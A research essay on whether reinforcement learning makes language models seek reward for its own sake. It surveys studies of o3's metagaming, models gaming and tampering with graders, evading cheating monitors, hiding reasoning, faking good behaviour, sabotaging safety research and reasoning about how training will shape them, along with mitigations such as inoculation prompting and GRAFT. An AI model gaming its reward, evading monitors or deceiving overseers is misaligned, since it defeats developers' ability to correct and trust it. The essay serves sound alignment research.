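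"Convergently" seems too strong for the evidence from contrastive beliefs. The method found a clear tendency to side with the grader in o3 and gpt-oss-120b, next to none in the original Kimi K2.5, and no increase from RLVR in Olmo 3. The narrower claim that reinforcement learning can make a capable model side with its grader is well supported. The Olmo 3 result doesn't contradict that claim, but it does count against the idea that any training with automatic rewards will have a large effect of this kind. Testing Olmo 3.1 would be a fairly direct way to investigate further, since it differs from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 only in its longer RLVR. If more training makes models side with their graders, Olmo 3.1 should show a stronger tendency to do so.

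## Can anyone tell whether reward is wanted for its own sake?

Even if Olmo 3.1 turned out to strongly favour what it believes its grader rewards, that wouldn't show that it values reward as an end. The contrastive experiments measure how much a model's behaviour depends on this belief, but not why it does.

When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees at least four possible readings. The model may use "reward" loosely, to mean doing well. It may be imitating the AIs it has read about, which often talk this way. It may want reward as a means to something else, such as protecting a goal that training could otherwise change. Or it may value reward for its own sake. Another possibility is that the model has a habit triggered only by signs of grading. For example, after practising on thousands of coding tasks with hidden tests, it may think about graders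 only when it sees a test file.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

In March 2026, OpenAI described a kind of reasoning it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation in its prompt. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how the grading works or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

OpenAI tested versions of o3 from before its safety training, using tests designed by Apollo Research. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of good conduct and on hard engineering tasks. In the conduct tests, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On the engineering tasks, this share stayed at zero while metagaming rose, so its metagaming there was about grading more broadly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase,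 because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed.

o3 probably used some of these words loosely. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and increasingly wrote "watchers" or "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. In five of the tests, it wrote "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and used the word for almost anything to do with deception or evaluation. So when o3 wrote "reward", it may not have meant the number used in training. But o3 also searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there, which a model that only wanted to do good work would have little reason to do.

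Imitation of stories could explain where these thoughts came from, but not why they became more common during reinforcement learning, which rewarded results and supplied no new stories. OpenAI also found no case of o3 adopting a villainous persona, as some other models have after training on bad behaviour. That is only weak evidence against imitation, since an AI in a story can chase reward without being a villain.

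The idea of a habit tied to obvious grading has more support. In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled replies from ChatGPT. (The two figures come from different models, and safety training may have lowered both.)

One test, though, is hard to explain as a simple habit. o3 had to answer questions after learning that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. During training, it wrote more and more about the evaluation. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block its release, and OpenAI saw no such increase. o3 was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, so a habit triggered by any mention of evaluation should have grown in both. What o3 wrote depended on the consequences of its score. It may have cared about its release, or it may just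 have found the first version strange, because good answers are seldom penalized in tests.

### Wanting to be kept

A model that cares about being released may not care about reward at all. Redwood Research therefore treats reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker". A motive is fit, in this sense, if it causes behaviour that leads training and the developers to keep the motive. A fitness-seeker wants to be kept, or wants something that leads almost directly to being kept, such as reward.

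Besides models that want reward on the episode or return on the current action, Redwood describes the "deployment influence seeker". This model wants to be the one doing the work after release, and will give up reward if necessary. Like reward-seeking, this is a single goal that applies to every task, and the model has no further goal behind it, as a schemer does.

Details of the training method could favour stranger motives related to wanting reward. Redwood mentions a model that wants to score higher than other attempts at the same task. Under GRPO, when all eight attempts in a group succeed, each gets zero credit, but an attempt that made the other seven fail would get $+0.875$. Another possibility is a model that wants above all for its developers never to notice anything they would want to fix.

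In most of its work, the sales agent would behave in much the same way whichever of these motives it had. The situations below are invented, and each should reveal one motive, provided the agent has no other and believes what the company tells it:

| What the agent wants or does | Situation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | It may set its own score to 1, after which the company will retire it | Sets the score |
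| Return on the current action | A pushy first email earns that email a bonus of 0.2 but cuts the chance of renewal, credited only to later messages, from 50% to 20% | Sends the email |
| To stay in use | It earns reward for honestly reviewing another copy's messages, and finds cheating that would get both copies withdrawn | Keeps quiet |
| A distant goal of its own | The company will replace it with a successor that has the same goal | Accepts, whereas an agent that wants to stay in use objects |
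| To do well, which it calls "reward" | It finds that the database counts free months as renewals | Reports the bug and goes on selling |
| To please the company | The company says that it doesn't want free months, though the script still pays for them | Stops granting them |
| Imitates AIs in stories | The job and the bug stay the same, but its instructions address it as a human account manager | Stops exploiting the bug |
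| Follows a habit tied to visible grading | A grading script lies in its folder, but the company has disconnected it | Still tailors its work to the script |

Redwood expects real models to have mixed motives, which would make the results harder to interpret. An agent that mainly wants reward but cares slightly about a distant goal would still take the offer in the first row, because the immediate reward matters more to it. The test would not detect the weaker motive, which could still affect the agent's behavior whenever it could pursue the distant goal without losing reward.

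### An offer the model has to believe

Redwood calls a test like the one in the first row an "honest test". In its fullest form, developers give a model control of its own weights and training inside a sealed container, tell the model it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

The test depends on the model trusting the developers, but the model has reason to suspect that they will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it to stop. Redwood suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe them, but acknowledges that both may fail.

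Disbelief in an offer can make accepting it much weaker evidence that an agent wants reward. Suppose that agents that want reward accept a believable offer 90% of the time, and agents that want to stay in use accept it 5% of the time. The agents that want reward are then 18 times as likely to accept. But if only a fifth of each group believes the offer, and the rest guess at what the testers want and accept 60% of the time, the acceptance rates become 66% and 49%. The agents that want reward are then only about 1.3 times as likely to accept.

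Bronson Schoen, who wrote OpenAI's post on metagaming with Jenny Nitishinskaya, found o3 close to this second case. Some people who saw its reasoning called it "just" a seeker of reward on the current episode, and so worried less. Schoen concluded that nobody could tell what it was. Nearly any mention of reward set off extremely long reasoning about the real purpose of the task, including guesses about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. In one case, the prompt stated that people would review the model's reasoning if it exploited a hint about the grading, and o3 reasoned that this was a bluff to scare it. A reader can find support for almost any motive in such reasoning.

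Another researcher replied that the cheating was informative even if the reasoning was muddled. A schemer, or a model that wanted to be released, would be foolish to cheat so crudely, because developers can easily train that behaviour away. Schoen thought a schemer might sensibly take the risk, because companies rarely respond to ordinary cheating with the kind of retraining that would change a model's deeper goals. OpenAI later released o3. At this stage, o3 had also had no training that would teach it to expect bad consequences from visible cheating. And a model with a distant goal might find that pursuing reward directly works so well that it rarely needs to think about the goal.

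Schoen doesn't believe that this version of o3 was coherently pursuing a secret long-term aim, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. Schoen worries that developers will see loose evidence of reward-seeking and conclude that nothing else lies behind it. Schoen has the stronger argument about o3. The other researcher's point should carry more weight for a model that has gone through heavy safety training and knows that developers are looking for this kind of cheating.

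Newer models may be harder to test this way, because they respond more to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a honeypot, a staged task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Wanting a good score would explain Fable 5.2's reaction, but so would wanting to stay in use, or taking the sentence as a sign that nobody wanted the shortcut.

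Developers could try to convince a model that no grader is present and see whether it still seeks approval. But Redwood points out that a fitness-seeker may act as though it is in training however strong the evidence against this, in which case removing the grader would not change its behaviour. Training could favour such a model, because one that stops seeking reward whenever it thinks training is over will lose reward each time it is wrong. Redwood adds that training may favour it only weakly if models are never very confident, during training, that they have been released.

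### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer, and has set out three conditions that a published counterexample would have to meet:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the finished task and the finished task without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
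2. This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The late version of o3 that broke its promise in 87% of attempts is not evidence of wanting reward for its own sake. It broke the promise to finish its task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward, and it did not tamper with the reward signal.

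A fair test would have the sales agent choose between granting a free month, which the database will wrongly record as a renewal, and winning a real renewal that the database will miss. If the agent chose the free month in 80 of 100 independent trials, the standard error would be four percentage points, so the true rate of that choice would probably be above 70%. The company would then have to find the agent making similar choices in other kinds of work, and show that it had also tried to influence the signal.

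These conditions suit a forecast because people with different theories can agree on whether a result meets them, but they don't identify a terminal motive. An agent that expected low scores to lead to retraining might choose the false record every time to protect some other goal, and it could meet all three. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would fail the third if it was sure that the company would catch any tampering and cancel the reward.

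Turner also poses a stricter question, and answering it requires further evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stories about AI. Researchers could reproduce the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are removed, or trace it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone. Such evidence would make imitation an unlikely explanation, but the agent could still have an ulterior goal.

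### Thinking about the next update

A model that is protecting a goal has to consider how its actions in training will change the model itself, which a model that cares only about its current score has no reason to do. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests of GLM-5.3, a language model developed in China. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely later. When choosing what to do, it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

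Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". They had not tried to elicit it, and it appeared in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but a scheming model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, training could first strengthen a model's concern with scores and later lead it to treat scores as a means to other goals.

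Even a clear case of such reasoning would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but can tell that the grader expects another. It gives the expected answer, reasoning that this will keep training from eroding its honesty.

A model that wanted only reward would have given the same answer, and so would one that was following the task's instructions, so only the written reasoning would be evidence that a model wanted reward as a means to something else. GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training only occasionally, but its transcripts show that a model can consider, without prompting, how its actions will shape what it becomes. We should therefore be less confident that a reward-seeking model has no other aim.

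### When the reasoning goes quiet

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), would be better evidence if training did not affect it. OpenAI warns that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may only make it better at avoiding detection. Penalising only the final answer may also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which models were penalised for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated in a certain way. The models then left it out of their reasoning as well, although nothing penalised the reasoning directly.

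This makes some of o3's apparent improvement hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write about its grading. In the test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. o3's bad behaviour in that test seemed to come at least partly from concern about the consequences for its release or abilities, which suggests a motive other than reward on the current episode.

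The honest tests have the same problem. Redwood warns that if developers train a model on these tests until it passes, the model may learn only to disbelieve the offer, or training may replace a reward-seeker they could notice with a model that wants to be kept and hides this. Each time developers use a test to correct a model, the next result from that test is less informative.

Researchers can also test a model by altering its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, it became somewhat more likely to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on those representations. To learn whether the model wanted approval for its own sake, researchers would have to find an internal representation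 of any further goal that approval might serve, suppress it, and see whether the model still sought approval.

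## Which training choices tip the balance?

Developers can change how they train a model even if they can't tell why it seeks approval. In the formal models of training, the variety of tasks and the AI's starting habits both affect whether reward-seeking spreads. Developers also decide how to divide up the reward, how well to protect it against cheating, and how long to wait for a result. Researchers have usually measured how these choices affect success or cheating, and rarely how they affect what a model wants.

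### Partial credit

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared denser and sparser rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent looks up transport and accommodation, then writes an itinerary that must follow common-sense rules and the customer's limits, such as a budget. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO and changed only the reward.

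Their sparse reward paid only for an itinerary that passed every check. The dense reward also paid for the share of checks passed and for passing every check of one kind. The semi-sparse reward left out the shares, and the staged reward started dense and became sparse during training. These are the success rates on 1,000 test queries:

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Staged |
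|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback alone is not enough, because the sparse reward never came first. But it came second at two of the three sizes, within two points of the best. A success rate near 50% on 1,000 queries has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain gaps that small.

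The sparse reward probably did well because success was never very rare. The models had first learned from 1,198 successful examples. At the start, only about 17% of the largest model's groups of eight attempts would have contained no success if all queries were equally hard. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on hard queries alone, its success rate reached only 25.9%, compared with 49.9% when it trained on a mixture of difficulties.

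Longer tasks make partial credit more valuable. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found that GRPO's success rate fell from 76.7% on short tasks to 53.5% on long ones. Between 39% and 47% of attempts were partial successes, which earned the same zero reward as complete failures. Crediting milestones improved on GRPO by a relative 26% to 74%, with the larger gains on longer tasks.

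None of this shows what the agents wanted. Researchers could find out more by giving contrasting beliefs about the grader to Wu and colleagues' four kinds of agent, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

The earlier equations imply that cheating has the greatest advantage when honest work rarely succeeds, and some evidence fits this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models that trained on easier coding problems took longer to learn to cheat and ended up cheating less. To check whether the cheating had only been postponed, the researchers doubled the training from 400 steps to 800, and the rate of cheating hardly changed. Partial credit might have a similar effect, since it also gives honest work some reward, but the study varied the difficulty of the problems, not the density of the reward.

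Sparse feedback can also lead to repetitive behaviour rather than reward-seeking. Zhang describes an "echo trap", reported in a study of the RAGEN training system, in which agents rewarded only once per episode settled into repeating a few safe behaviours.

### When a step becomes the goal

Partial credit is also risky. Suppose the company notices that customers who negotiate usually renew, and starts rewarding the sales agent for every day of negotiation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible result.

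The model has three states: waiting, a means and an end. Waiting gives no reward, the means gives a reward of $-1$ per step, and the end gives a large reward $M$. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From the means, it can stay or go to the end, after which it has to wait again.

For the sales agent, let each step be a day, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$. A customer takes 100 days on average to start negotiating, a day of negotiation costs 1, and a renewal earns 20. The whole cycle takes 102 days, so an agent that closes every deal earns

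$$\frac{20 - 1}{102} \approx 0.19 \text{ per day.}$$

If each day of negotiation earns a bonus of 2, it scores $+1$ instead of $-1$. Closing every deal then scores $21/102$, or about 0.21 per day, while negotiating forever scores 1 per day. An agent that maximizes its score therefore never closes a deal, and the company loses 1 every day.

Marklund and colleagues define the value $V_*(s)$ of a situation as the reward it can be expected to lead to, relative to the long-run average. A faulty reward $\hat r$ mixes this value with the true reward $r$. Apart from shifts and changes of scale,

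$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

For any mixture $\beta$, however small, the best policy under $\hat r$ stays at the means forever if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

Developers can teach a system to value a means for its own sake without adding a reward bonus for it. When people choose between two short pieces of behaviour, they tend to consider where each one is heading, but the usual method for learning a reward from such choices assumes that they consider only the immediate benefit. In Marklund and colleagues' model, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward is the optimal value function $V_*$ plus a constant. For example, a manager who prefers emails that get a reply, because of what a reply could lead to, may train a reward model to score replies as valuable in themselves.

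Paying for changes in progress avoids the trap. Give each situation a progress score $\Phi(s)$ and pay the difference at every step. The payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

so the agent gains nothing by lingering. In the example, the company would pay 2 when negotiations open and take it back when they end.

The theorem concerns the best policy for a given reward, and Marklund and colleagues trained no models to test it. The failure it describes also differs from reward-seeking, because an agent could come to value negotiation without ever thinking about a grader. Rewarding renewals alone avoids this failure, though a renewal is only a means to what the company and its customers ultimately want.

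### What cheating teaches

Training on exploitable tests greatly increased gpt-oss-120b's tendency to side with its grader. Such training may also make models behave badly in ways unrelated to tests, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes that experiment. The model learned about several ways to cheat, either from hints in its prompt or from synthetic documents. It then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in six unrelated tests, including by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and faking good behaviour.

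Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A likely explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character. Emergent misalignment differs from reward-seeking, since helping a malicious user, for example, earns the model no reward.

Later studies with open models found anything from a clear effect to none:

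| Study | Models | How the models learned of the tricks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Hints or documents | Strong, in all six tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, gpt-oss | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | By trial and error | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints | Clear |

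Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got most of their models to cheat, but the misalignment varied across models and tests. In their worst case, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 14.8% misalignment across the tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model worked as a trading assistant and could get its role at the firm expanded by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. It invented one in 71% of attempts. On a standard set of questions about its character, only 4.4% of its answers were misaligned.

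In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no hints or documents. They also used more varied tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, though gpt-oss-120b nearly found one by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated often and sought reward more than before, but they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests. The one exception was a test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training.

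The cheating only partly carried over to new tasks. In a maze task, the models rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, but when they did, they found and exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that training taught the models a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them. They saw almost no undesired behaviour where the reward was neither clear nor easy to guess.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports broad misalignment in Llama 3.3 models trained on coding problems with incorrect tests, which made honest solutions fail. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

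It is unclear why the studies disagree. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 aren't immune, since both can become broadly misaligned by imitating bad examples. Hints and documents may present cheating as a single recognisable trait, which leads the model to adopt other bad traits associated with it. A model that finds individual tricks by trial and error may never form that association. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post also knew of several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way that had all failed and gone unpublished, so the published results may overstate how often it happens.

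The evidence that exploitable rewards increase reward-seeking on similar tasks is more consistent, though the size of the effect varies by model and was smaller in Kimi K2.5. Developers also need to check the examples they use before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned to cheat when just 1% of these examples showed cheating, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

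### Telling the model to cheat

If developers can't remove every flaw, they can try to change what a model learns from exploiting one. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and dropping the request afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked a model for code that worked only on the tests it was given. In a simpler case, from another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capital letters.

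This might work for two reasons. First, if the model cheats because it was asked to, training strengthens obedience rather than an inclination to cheat. Second, the request leaves less for training to change. Raising the rate of cheating from 1% of attempts to 99% increases the log-odds by 9.2, but if the request alone brings the rate to 90%, training has to add only 2.4. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts which elicit more of the behaviour before training suppress it better afterwards.

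In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models still cheated in training, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and some of their highest misalignment rates came from inoculated models. When a reader asked about this, the researchers agreed that the results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

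A bigger problem is that the behaviour may remain in the model and reappear when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that called the model malicious and evil. It later gave misaligned answers even under a prompt that called it a direct, honest assistant.

Reinforcement learning may reduce this problem, because the model learns from its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt then had no effect, but the training prompt itself still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

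Good behaviour can also get tied to the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that rewording the prompt during training helps both wanted and unwanted traits carry over to ordinary use.

In theory, inoculation should turn a model that cheats for reward into one that cheats when asked. None of these studies tested this by changing what the inoculated model believed about its grader.

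Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents changed what the model said about cheating but not the associations that led from cheating to broader misalignment.

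### A harmless way to want reward

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes accepting some reward-seeking and controlling what kind it is. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task and nothing more. This desire is the "spillway", named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. When flawed rewards then reinforced cheating, they would strengthen this limited desire instead of a desire for power.

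Once the model is deployed, the developers would satisfy the desire by telling it that it will receive full marks whatever it does. They would tell the sales agent, for example, that this conversation already counts as a renewal. The agent would then have no reason to give away free months, and it would act on its other motives.

This method works only if the agent believes the company and has kept some other motives. If the desire for a score had displaced everything else during training, a satisfied agent might see no reason to serve the customer. The method also doesn't prevent cheating by reflex, which doesn't depend on wanting a score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* accepts that the method will not keep working as AIs become vastly more capable.

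*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on documents about a fictional AI with this desire, then on 200 worked examples, and finally on coding problems with faulty tests. They measured how often the trained model cheated on new problems:

| Method | Cheating after training |
|---|---:|
| Spillway, with worked examples | About 10% |
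| Spillway, documents only | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact trick | About 0% |

The failure with documents alone fits Jose and Stastny's result. The comparison with inoculation is unfair because the inoculated models had no extra training beforehand. The worked examples also showed the same trick that reinforcement learning later rewarded, and developers who knew the trick in advance could screen it out. Only ten problems were left for testing.

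The training didn't quite produce the intended motive either. When its desire for a score was unsatisfied, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. It had apparently learned to associate being unsatisfied with cheating, which is closer to a habit than to a desire for a score.

### Putting the cheating where it can be removed

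Developers often have a program or second model, called a monitor, look for cheating, and they reduce the reward when it finds some. This makes the monitor part of the grader. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Qwen3-8B had to write a sum that reached a target, using each given number once. The model returned both its solution and the test used to check that solution, so it could cheat by weakening the test.

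The monitor could detect only tests that passed everything. When Ward and colleagues penalised those tests, the model stopped writing them. In about 26% of attempts, it instead deleted the rule about using each number once, and the monitor detected no cheating.

Ward and colleagues, who include Turner, propose a method called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which weights to update. They add two small sets of neurons to the model, a permanent set and a temporary set that they will delete. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the temporary set. Otherwise, it changes both. The model also practises on other coding problems that offer no way to cheat, with only the permanent set active.

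Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning. When Ward and colleagues added and deleted the neurons without sorting the updates, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

In this task, the undetectable tricks never became common, probably because the model already earned full reward from the detectable one. In smaller experiments, models used both kinds throughout training, and deleting the neurons still removed most of the cheating.

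GRAFT can fail if the deleted neurons have learned only the detectable tricks, or if the model cheats so often that it never practises honest work. It also sometimes reduces the model's skill at the task, because some of what the model learns about the task is stored in the deleted neurons. Ward and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single-turn tasks. For longer tasks, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded attempts.

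The method also depends on a monitor that catches at least some cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that suppressed about 63% of cheating without needing labelled examples of it.

GRAFT has a more basic limit as a remedy for reward-seeking, because it sorts attempts by what the model did and not by why. A reward-seeking sales agent serves customers honestly whenever the database is accurate. The monitor would not flag those attempts, so training on them would strengthen the agent's interest in the database, including in the permanent weights. After the deletion, the agent might have lost its ways of cheating but still want the row to read "renewed".

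### A result 90 days away

In TravelPlanner, the checks run as soon as the agent finishes its itinerary. The sales agent normally has no access to its reward, so its only information is how the company says it measures results and what customers tend to do.

The agent therefore predicts its reward mostly by predicting what the customer will do. A reward-seeker differs from an agent that wants renewals only because it also thinks about the last links in the chain that leads to reward, such as the script and the database.

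Companies can choose how much of those last links the agent sees. The late version of o3 ignored a request for an odd number after a stray note revealed a grader, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly behaved well when they couldn't guess the reward. So keeping the grading script out of the agent's files would probably reduce reward-seeking behaviour. But it might not remove the motive, and an agent that assumes it is always being graded may look for the script.

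When the company scores the agent also matters. Suppose the agent can spend the first month persuading a customer to move all its records into the product. This irritates customers but makes it harder for them to leave, which raises the renewal rate by 20 percentage points. If the company scores customer satisfaction on day 30, training discourages the tactic. If it scores renewals on day 90, training encourages the tactic, and about 50 episodes with it and 50 without are enough to reveal the benefit. The longer episode would also encourage the agent to help customers patiently with setting up the product.

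A company could get results sooner by having a model forecast on day 10 whether the customer will renew, but training would then reward the agent for a favorable forecast, even if the customer didn't renew.

Redwood Research suggests discouraging models from looking beyond the episode, for example by sometimes changing an old episode's stored reward. If training never uses the changed reward, an agent gains nothing by planning around it. Cancelling a reward after a refund lengthens the episode, because training uses the corrected reward.

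Longer tasks seem to involve more cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents that were already trained and measured a "reward hacking gap" that doesn't show up in ordinary validation scores. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and it reached 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the measured hacking may be honest failure to make a large program work. Since the benchmark didn't train the agents, it can't show whether training on long tasks made them cheat more.

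No published experiment appears to have varied the delay of a reward on its own. Fu and colleagues come closest, but they varied the number of problems in a task and how the reward was divided, and they measured success. Wu and colleagues tested interference from outside events, which often comes with delay, by making the agent's tools fail at random during training. Failure rates of up to 5% did little harm, but a rate of 10% clearly lowered final success. With about nine tool calls per attempt, a 10% failure rate disrupts roughly six attempts in ten.

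An experiment on delay would be fairly easy to run with simulated customers. Researchers could compute each result immediately but withhold it from the training algorithm for a set number of updates, to measure the effect of training on old data. Separately, they could tell some copies of the model that the result comes within a minute and others that it comes in 90 days, to see whether expecting a long wait affects how much a model thinks about its grader. Without such an experiment, the entry for delay below is based only on the policy gradient formula.

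| Training choice | Likely effect on reward-seeking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Unclear; honest work pays more often, but steps may become goals | Success measured; steps becoming goals proved in a simple model |
| Easier tasks | Lowers it | Measured for cheating only |
| Exploitable grader | Raises it, by an amount that depends on the model | Measured |
| Penalties for detected cheating | May raise it, by giving the model a monitor to outwit | Evasion measured; motive argued |
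| Inoculation prompting | Should lower it outside training | Mixed results for cheating and misalignment; motive argued |
| Spillway motivation | Raises a limited form on purpose, then satisfies it | One early experiment |
| GRAFT | Removes tricks, perhaps not the motive | Measured for cheating only |
| Hiding the grader | Lowers the behaviour, perhaps not the motive | Indirect observations |
| Longer episodes | Make slower plans worthwhile, honest or not | Argued |
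| Longer wait, all else equal | None directly; older data and more noise | Derived from the formula; no experiment |
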